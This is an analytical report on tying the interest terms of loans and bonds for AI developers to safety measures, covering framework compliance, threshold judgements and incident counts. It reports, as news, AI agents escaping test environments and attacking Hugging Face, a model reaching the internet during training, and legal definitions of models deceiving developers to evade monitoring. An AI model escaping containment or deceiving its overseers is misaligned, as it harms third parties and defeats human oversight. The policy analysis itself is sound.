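# Measurable safety indicators for loans and bonds to AI developers

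## How performance-linked debt works and what its measure must satisfy

Performance-linked debt is borrowed money whose cost depends partly on whether the borrower reaches a non-financial target, such as a cut in emissions. The best-known kind is the sustainability-linked loan. The borrower can spend it on anything, whereas a green loan pays only for green projects. Banks made almost no sustainability-linked loans before 2017. Auzepy, Bannier and Martin (2023), in *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?*, put the volume at just over $2 billion in 2017 and more than $310 billion by the end of 2021.

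The same device could in principle reward or penalise an AI company for how safely it behaves. Safety-linked debt is a loan or bond whose terms change with a measure of the borrower's AI safety performance. The main difficulty is the measure, because AI safety has no unit comparable to the tonnes of carbon dioxide that auditors know how to count. The candidates are compliance with the company's own safety policy, counts of incidents, grades from outside assessors, spending on safety research, and test results.

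### Loans, bonds, margins and covenants

A loan is money that a bank or group of banks lends under a contract with the borrower. A bond is a debt that a company divides into tradable pieces and sells to investors, who collect regular interest (the coupon) until the company repays them. A handful of banks can renegotiate a loan over a few weeks, but bond terms are hard to change after the sale because bondholders are numerous and change from day to day. *A Borrower's Guide to Sustainability-Linked Loan Terms* (2023), by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives this difficulty as one reason bond investors typically want an outside opinion on the targets beforehand, while banks often do without one.

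Interest on a corporate loan usually combines a market reference rate, which neither side controls, with a margin, which the lender adds for lending to that particular company. Bankers measure margins in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A step-up is an agreed rise in the interest rate after a missed target.

Many companies also keep a revolving credit facility, a credit line that they can draw, repay and draw again. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments* (2025) describes a five-year line of this kind. The margin applies only to money the company has drawn, so a safety term on an undrawn line would have little effect.

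Sometimes the company whose conduct matters does not owe the debt. Instead, the debt is owed by a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for a single transaction, which also holds the asset, such as a building full of chips. The deal may include a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to cover part of the lenders' loss if the payer defaults. A safety term in such a deal has to name the company whose safety it measures, and that company has to gain or lose money when the borrowing cost changes.

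A covenant is a promise in the contract. If the borrower breaks it, the lender gains rights, which can include demanding early repayment. The law firm Sidley's *The Lucrative AI Debt Market Disrupting Traditional Debt Lending* describes financial covenants as thresholds that lenders check continuously, quarterly or half-yearly, so that they can step in before the borrower misses a payment. A performance-linked margin is milder because missing the target changes the loan's price but the loan continues.

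### From a KPI to a change in the margin

The *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) are the usual rulebook for sustainability-linked loans. The Loan Market Association (LMA), the trade body for lending in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, publishes them with its American and Asia-Pacific counterparts. The principles are voluntary, but lenders use them to decide whether a loan deserves the "sustainability-linked" label. The LMA still listed the March 2025 edition in November 2026.

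For example, a manufacturer might borrow $1 billion for five years. If the reference rate is 4% and the margin is 200 basis points, the company pays 6% interest, or $60 million a year.

1. The company and its banks choose a key performance indicator (KPI), the quantity that will stand for its performance. They pick the carbon dioxide its factories emit, which came to 100,000 tonnes last year, and write the scope, the calculation method and that baseline into the contract.
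2. They set a performance target, the level the KPI must reach by a stated date, for each year of the loan: 95,000 tonnes in the first year, 90,000 in the second, and so on down to 75,000.
3. After each year the company reports its figure to the lenders.
4. An independent reviewer, often an auditor, verifies the figure. The LMA requires this check. It only recommends an outside opinion before signing.
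5. The margin moves, in this contract by 5 basis points. If the factories emitted 94,000 tonnes in the first year, the margin falls to 195 basis points and the company saves $500,000 over the next year. If they emitted 97,000, it rises to 205 and the company pays $500,000 more.

The company therefore pays 10 basis points more on $1 billion if it misses the target than if it meets it. That is $1 million a year, against an interest bill of $60 million. If cutting those 5,000 tonnes costs more than $1 million a year, the loan alone gives the company no financial reason to cut them. With an adjustment of 50 basis points each way, the difference would be $10 million a year.

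In practice, adjustments tend to be small. In 2023 Slaughter and May described the economic incentives as limited, and noted that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had made the same criticism. Some contracts have no penalty for missing a target. In the sample that Auzepy and colleagues studied, 40% of loans explicitly charged more for a missed target, while 17% only offered a discount for meeting one.

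Lenders have also kept these terms separate from the loan's default provisions. According to Pinsent Masons' *Sustainability-linked loans provisions updated by the LMA*, the template contract terms of August 2026 provide that breaking a sustainability provision does not by itself put the borrower in default under the general clauses. Instead, the margin changes, or the lenders can vote to remove the loan's sustainability-linked label, for example after a prolonged breach or repeated failures to deliver the yearly compliance certificate. An AI developer that borrowed on these terms and missed its safety target would pay somewhat more interest and suffer some embarrassment. Lenders who wanted the power to demand early repayment would have to negotiate a separate covenant.

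### The tests for a KPI

Under the LMA principles a KPI has to pass five tests:

- **Material and core.** It concerns something central to the business and of high strategic significance. A software company's office recycling would fail.
- **Consistent with strategy.** It fits the sustainability strategy that the borrower already has.
- **Measurable.** The borrower can quantify it by a consistent method, so that this year's figure and last year's mean the same thing.
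- **Externally verifiable, where feasible.** An outsider can check it.
- **Able to be benchmarked.** Lenders can compare it with an outside reference, such as an industry standard or the figures of similar companies, and so judge whether a target is hard.

The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), the bond market's trade body, publishes a parallel document, the *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (June 2024), and still presented that edition as current in 2026. Its tests are nearly the same, but the surrounding guidance differs in several ways that would matter to an AI developer.

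| Point | LMA loan principles, March 2025 | ICMA bond principles, June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside verifiability of the KPI | Required where feasible | Expected, with no such qualification |
| Borrower's control over the KPI | Absent from the KPI tests | KPI should be "under management's control" |
| Targets and the law | Targets must exceed what regulation requires | No such rule |
| Frequency of targets | One per KPI per year, with exceptions for good reason | No yearly rule; in practice often one target in the bond's life |
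| Verified results | Go to the lenders; publication where appropriate | Should be public |

The loan rules have a stricter standard for what counts as an achievement, while the bond rules require more public disclosure. Publishing a verified safety figure would be valuable in AI because regulators, customers and rival developers could also use it, and they would not see a private report to a bank syndicate.

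Actual loans often fall short of the tests. Auzepy and colleagues scored loans made to American and EU companies from 2017 to 2022 on six criteria drawn from the loan principles, and the average score was 3.47 out of 6. Most KPIs were measurable and matched the borrower's stated strategy. But 42% of the loans used KPIs that were not financially material under the accounting standard used in the study, only 15% had a clear benchmark, and only half had outside verification at least once a year. Loans with more KPIs scored lower.

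The researchers then compared companies that had taken such a loan with similar companies that had borrowed conventionally, and found no significant change in the borrowers' environmental, social and governance ratings afterwards. This result is discouraging but not decisive. A loan tied to water use, for example, could work as intended and barely change such a broad rating. The researchers also cite one study that found improvement and another that found deterioration after loans with little disclosure. Nearly all these loans predate the 2023 edition of the principles, which, according to Slaughter and May, added requests for yearly targets and for targets beyond the legal minimum.

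### What the rules would ask of an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are all frontier developers, and each has published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what these frameworks usually contain. The developer names capability thresholds and tests whether its models are approaching them. It commits to stronger safeguards on a model's use as the model nears a threshold, and to tighter security around its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). It also sets conditions for halting development or deployment if those protections are inadequate.

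These frameworks are the closest thing the industry has to the sustainability strategy a lender would look for, but they lack some of the precision a loan contract needs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of developers, found that the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The first two are almost exactly what the tests of measurability and outside verification require.

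The rules for targets are harder to meet. A target must be a material improvement on "business as usual", meaning what the company would have done anyway. Frontier developers are growing so fast that many of their metrics rise without extra effort. For instance, a target to increase safety spending by a fixed amount each year might require nothing beyond normal hiring.

A target must also go beyond what regulation requires, including, under the LMA's *Guidance on Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025), laws that will take effect during the loan. Lenders can make a reasonable guess at the emissions rules a cement company will face in five years, but AI law is much less settled. The Future of Life Institute observed that developers were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A promise that is voluntary when the parties sign may be compulsory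 by the second year, after which the lenders would be paying the developer to obey the law.

The LMA recommends at least three years of past measurements where feasible, so that lenders can tell an ambitious target from an easy one. But AI developers revise their frameworks, so three years of compliance figures could measure compliance with three different versions. The LMA says missing history should not exclude a borrower if the parties find another way to make the targets robust. The other ways are comparison with peers or with science, but AI safety has few peers to compare and little science to draw on.

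Two further tests deserve as much weight as the official five. One is that the borrower must be able to influence the measure, since otherwise price changes are only a gamble on its interest bill. ICMA states this requirement explicitly for bonds, and the LMA guidance includes it for loans. The LMA guidance warns, for example, that a company may have little direct influence over an outside agency's rating of it, because the agency can change its method.

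The borrower must also be unable to improve the measure without becoming safer. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. Neither set of principles contains this requirement as a general test, although the LMA guidance touches on it when it cautions that more "green" investment does not guarantee lower emissions. The manufacturer in the example could hit its target by selling its dirtiest factory, which would go on emitting under a new owner. Lenders know that trick, and the template terms that Pinsent Masons describe let the parties reopen the targets after a sale that materially affects the KPI. Nobody has listed the comparable tricks for AI safety measures.

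The two tests conflict. A developer has full control over its safety budget and can raise that budget without making any model safer. An independent expert's verdict would be harder for the developer to manipulate, but also harder to predict or to improve by a given date.

Existing contracts offer some help with a field that changes this quickly. The parties can sign a "sleeping" loan, which sets out how the margin will adjust but leaves the KPI and targets to be agreed later. The LMA allows up to twelve months for this, and the borrower may not call the loan sustainability-linked in the meantime. An amendment clause can deal with a KPI that stops being relevant, as a test of AI models might once every new model passes it. The LMA updated its guidance again on 3 November 2026, adding a question on KPIs for decarbonisation, according to its *Sustainable Lending* page.

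### Whether safety-linked debt to an AI developer exists

A web and news search in early December 2026 found no loan or bond to an AI developer whose terms change with a measure of its safety. The search was small and most loan contracts are private, so it could have missed such a deal. The closest match was a proposal for catastrophe bonds in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Investors in these bonds would lose money if a specified disaster happened, and the coupon would be designed to reward rigorous safety standards.

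Some contracts that are usually private became public in October 2026, when Anthropic filed for a stock market listing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes with which Anthropic can pay the chip company Broadcom carry 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. A frontier developer has thus already accepted an interest rate that is 400 basis points higher under conditions defined in a contract. The conditions Rijo highlights across Anthropic's financing contracts concern chip deliveries and revenue. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements before publishing them.

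## Compliance with the developer's own safety framework as the measure

The first candidate is a process measure, in which a lender would check whether the developer did what it promised in its safety framework. The lender would not have to judge how dangerous a model is. The measure does well on several of the KPI tests because the promises are already in writing, they concern the core of the business, and the developer controls whether it keeps them. The measurability test is harder to meet because the frameworks mix promises that have a date with promises that depend on expert opinion.

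The frameworks also differ from company to company. METR compared twelve of them in December 2025. All twelve covered safeguards on deployment, but only nine gave the timing or frequency of evaluations, and only eight set conditions for halting development. A lender could compare two borrowers only on the commitments that both had made.

### Items an auditor could mark done or not done

An auditor could check whether a developer has complied with the parts of its framework listed below by looking at documents and their dates. Each part also raises a question that these records cannot answer.

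| Item | Evidence to check | What remains a judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation run before release | Dated test records, release date | Whether the tests drew out everything the model can do |
| Safety report published on time | Time of publication, time of release | Whether the report is accurate despite any redactions |
| Required safeguard in place at a threshold | Settings and access logs on release day | Whether the model had reached the threshold, and whether the safeguard is strong enough |
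| Deviation disclosed | The developer's notice | Whether there were other deviations that nobody noticed |
| Framework change published with reasons | Dated versions of the text | Whether the change was material |

The right-hand column contains most of what matters for safety. OpenAI, for instance, promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability. An auditor can confirm that a committee met before the release and recorded its approval, but only a safety expert can judge whether the committee was right, and two experts may disagree. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is still developing. METR found that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks, which would make an auditor's job easier.

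Anthropic has written at least one goal in a form close to a loan target. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past goals, lists a February 2026 promise about jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model past its safeguards. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic would have an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had rated its confidence of success as "moderate" from the start, which would help a lender tell an ambitious target from an easy one. But the proof of success was a report in which Anthropic compared its own findings with the outsiders', and a lender would want someone else to make that comparison.

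The simplest KPI would be the share of items completed, such as 19 out of 20. That gives a late web page the same weight as a missing safeguard, so a contract would need to name some items that, if not completed, mean the developer misses the KPI regardless of its score.

### A disputed release scored as a KPI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In that framework, OpenAI promises to put safeguards in place before it releases a model with a high rating (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI activated its cybersecurity safeguards, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that it had left out another set.

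OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, when cybersecurity risk is high. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had implemented these safeguards before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the text. It said the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model had not shown such autonomy. But OpenAI also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

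Suppose OpenAI had owed the $1 billion loan described earlier, with a KPI requiring every safeguard in the framework to be in place at release. Most of the checklist would have been easy to score. OpenAI says the model went through its full testing and governance process, the safety report came out with the model, and the cybersecurity safeguards were on. Only the misbehaviour safeguards are in dispute, and to score them the auditor would have to decide what an unclear sentence means and whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for such autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

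OpenAI wrote in its safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, that it treated the model as High even though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

Whether the release counts as a miss therefore depends on how the loan treats ambiguous wording in the framework. Courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. If the lenders had written that rule into the loan and applied it to the framework, the release would probably have been a miss. Without the rule, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that it met the target, and a bank would have little reason to start an expensive dispute over a few basis points.

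Before the release, OpenAI's staff knew which safeguards were on. Outsiders could have found the problem on release day by comparing the safety report with the framework, and the Midas Project publicized it within about a week. But if the loan tested performance by calendar year, the reviewer would not have examined the release until early 2027, and its margin would have changed after that, about a year late.

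The sums would also have been small. In the earlier example, missing the target costs the borrower $1 million a year more than meeting it. The largest penalty for one violation of SB 53, the California law that has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, is also $1 million. A 400-basis-point step, like the one in Anthropic's chip notes, would cost $40 million a year on the same loan. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, California's Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

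### A failure the developer learned about from the victim

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

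An OpenAI spokesman said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the state (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

According to the complaint, OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This is the most important detail for a lender because a compliance KPI can only count deviations that somebody notices. If OpenAI's staff had honestly filled in a compliance checklist during the attack, they would have marked containment as done.

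Getting access to the developer's records is also a problem. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If an attorney general struggles to get the records, a bank's auditor will do no better just by asking. The bank's advantage is that it can refuse to lend, so it would have to secure access to test logs, internal incident records and staff before it signed.

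A lender could not count on whistleblowers either. SB 53 protects safety staff who take their concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who take them to lenders.

### A text the borrower can rewrite

The main weakness of this measure is that the borrower writes the framework and can change it. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original version of September 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The wording was already loose for a contract. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued version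 3.0, which substantially revised the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

If Anthropic had signed a loan on 1 January 2026 with the KPI "the borrower complies with its safety framework", the KPI would have lost its most demanding requirement within eight weeks, and Anthropic could have reported full compliance both before and after the change.

Revisions also came quickly. Anthropic lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between April and May 2026, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses another that took effect in July. An auditor reviewing 2026 would need at least six texts and would have to match each release to the right one, though Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, which make the changes easy to find.

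In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". It also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The published versions of Anthropic's framework confirm the finding for Anthropic, but for the other three it rests on the panel's reading of their documents.

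None of these changes would have counted as a failure under a KPI based on compliance. They would have made the KPI slightly easier to meet, because a company can more easily comply with a framework that promises less.

A lender could base a KPI only on the plans Anthropic sets for itself in its new policy. The policy now separates those plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, about which the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

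### A threshold the developer judges for itself

When a threshold is reached matters as much as how it is worded, because a developer's stronger safeguards usually become due when a model, or the company's research as a whole, reaches one. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline pace. AI has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

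The company's assessment shifted over about three months:

- **August 2026.** Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report it added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts.
- **2 November.** In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its stock market filing, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
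- **5 November.** METR, which had read the private report, published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By its calculation, Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.
- **6 November.** Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.
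- **9 November.** Anthropic dated the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- **10 November.** In a second amendment to its filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models.

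Zinner notes that the last two entries are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But an auditor who was asked in October whether the safeguards for this threshold were due would have had no good answer. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it, while Cotra thought the company had. It would be hard to defend changing an interest rate because of the difference between 1.97 and 2.

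A threshold that is met based on what a developer expects is even harder to verify, because the evidence includes forecasts. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. A small group of banks might see such material under a confidentiality agreement, but bondholders could not, because they trade in and out of the debt.

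Anthropic's early declaration was also the cautious choice. Benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for them will protect itself too late. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. A badly designed loan would have penalized both companies for this, because declaring a threshold adds safeguards to the checklist and so adds ways to miss the target. A contract could reduce the problem by giving developers that declare a threshold without definitive evidence a grace period, perhaps six months, before the new safeguards count.

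Some of those safeguards would be easier to audit than others. Anthropic plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical AI-development activity and uses AI to look for threats from human and AI insiders. An auditor could check whether the recording system exists and which activities it covers. The company also plans ambitious security research, but an auditor could not certify that the research is ambitious.

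### Freezing the text on the signing date

An obvious remedy is to attach the framework to the loan as it stood at signing. The developer could revise its public policy as often as it liked, but the lenders would keep measuring compliance against the attached copy. Under a loan signed before Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, for example, lenders could still have held the company to its earlier pause commitment.

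Anthropic's defence of dropping that commitment is also an argument against freezing. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could result in "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The argument may be right, but Anthropic wanted to be free of the promise, and the argument applies only to pauses.

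A broader objection, which does not depend on Anthropic's motives, is that old frameworks miss new dangers. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks but not loss of control, the danger shown by the escape of OpenAI's agents seven months later. A five-year loan tied to that version of the framework would have given Meta no reason to prevent a similar escape, and might have kept it running tests that were no longer informative.

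However, a developer convinced that its revised framework is safer can still adopt it, miss the frozen target and pay the step-up. If the step-up costs $1 million a year, the harm from an outdated text is trivial. At $40 million the objection is stronger, but so is the incentive. Any step-up large enough to change behaviour is also too large to ignore when the text is outdated.

A partial freeze looks more workable. The contract would fix a short list of dated items, such as running evaluations before release and publishing the report on time. The developer could replace the rest only if an independent reviewer certified that the new version protected people at least as well. Reviewers could still disagree about whether a new version met that test, but the dispute would happen before the change counted for the loan. For example, Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)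 dropped the pause but has sections on a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports and outside review of those reports, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether that was a fair exchange.

### The legal duty to follow a framework

Even if the framework's text were frozen, using compliance with it as a target would conflict with the rule that a sustainability-linked loan's targets must exceed what regulation requires. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its framework duties to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Before or when it releases a new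 frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

This covers most of the checklist at the start of this section. A company that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception covers only statements, so a developer that misread its own ambiguous wording could use it to defend a press release but not to excuse a missing safeguard.

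The law does not dictate how strict the framework must be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the minimum as very low: a company adopts a plan of its choice, communicates honestly about it and changes it as needed. If a developer adds a stricter promise to its framework, that promise therefore becomes a legal duty too and stops qualifying as a loan target. A company might avoid this by keeping a voluntary policy separate from its legal framework. Anthropic (2026) still described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary when it announced version 3.0.

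New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53. The legal minimum could also fall during a loan, because federal law can override SB 53 and a federal AI bill was before Congress in November 2026.

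The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, which would help an auditor, and at least one tier must lie beyond anything the model has reached. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* notes that the Act sends disclosures to regulators, whereas California's SB 53 makes them public. The Act's fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, and no plausible loan margin would add much to that.

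The comparison is closer in California, where the $1 million penalty is small for a company of this size and depends on one official deciding to sue. A loan that charged for the same failure could strengthen the incentive, even though it would break the LMA's rule. The bond principles have no such rule, so a bond could use compliance alone as its KPI and keep its label, provided the target improved on business as usual.

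A borrower that wanted the loan label would need targets stricter than the law. Some of these targets could be simple deadlines. SB 53 lets a developer publish its safety report on release day and announce a change to its framework up to 30 days after making it. A loan could require the report two weeks before release, and notice of any change before it takes effect. Under those terms, the Midas Project could have raised its objection to GPT-5.3-Codex while OpenAI still had time to add the safeguards or fix the wording.

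## Counts of safety incidents as the measure

A developer can follow its framework fully and still lose control of a model, so a lender might prefer to pay for results. The most obvious result to measure is the number of safety incidents in a year. Heavy industry has counted injuries for decades, and lenders know how to interpret those counts. But in AI there is no agreed definition of an incident. Depending on the definition, frontier developers had anywhere from almost no incidents to tens of thousands in 2026.

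### What California's law counts

SB 53, the California law that makes large developers follow their own frameworks, also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
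- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
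- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Unless a model deceives its developer, then, an event becomes reportable only after it has caused injury, death or a catastrophe.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

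A lender would not see these reports because they are exempt from California's public records law, though the state may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Starting in 2027, the reporting section requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly summary containing "anonymized and aggregated information". Unless the total were zero, a bank could not tell how many of the incidents involved its borrower.

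The loan contract could get around this by requiring the borrower to send the lenders a copy of whatever it files, which the reporting section does not forbid. But the lenders would still depend on the borrower to recognize an incident and file a report.

### Wider definitions and the counts for 2026

SB 53 has a second definition of "critical safety incident" for its whistleblower rules. As FindLaw reproduces it, this definition also covers property damage from unauthorized access to a model's weights. The phrase "critical safety incident as defined in SB 53" would therefore be ambiguous in a contract.

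SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a much broader definition of a safety incident. It covered events that "demonstrably" raise the risk of critical harm, whether or not any harm followed. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* entry includes a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, the escape of model weights, and critical failures of technical or administrative controls.

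The European Union's AI Act also defines incidents by harm, as SB 53 does, but sets a lower threshold. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report these incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and these reports are not public either. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

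Public databases are open to everyone but can include only incidents that become known. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers maintain, accepts reports of alleged harms and near harms involving any AI system. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the database's total for 2024 at 233 incidents. Many entries concern deepfakes, scams or other misuse, which a lender could not fairly count against one developer.

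The counts for 2026 differ even more. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which had caused no known harm. Her figure covers any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

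Officials may soon change the legal definition too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In November the state recommended wider incident reporting, though that is not yet law. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. If a loan used the statute's definition, an amendment could suddenly raise the borrower's count, so the parties would do better to write their own.

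### The September 2026 event under each definition

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during a training run in September 2026 and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

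| Definition | Does the event count? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, reporting rules | Probably not | No reported injury; the deception clause would need both deception and materially increased catastrophic risk |
| SB 53, whistleblower rules | Probably not | The added property-damage clause concerns access to weights |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Arguably | The model acted autonomously and a control failed, but the event also had to raise the risk of critical harm |
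| EU serious incident | Probably not | No reported harm to people, infrastructure, rights or property |
| AI Incident Database | Possibly | Near harms qualify, at the editors' discretion |
| The broad count that Mills describes | Yes | It includes bypassed guardrails and escapes from test environments |

The legally binding definitions would therefore not have covered the event, although OpenAI considered it serious enough to stop its most important work for eleven days.

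Even an attack that damages another company may not count as a reportable incident. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Attorney General still sued OpenAI over the attack.

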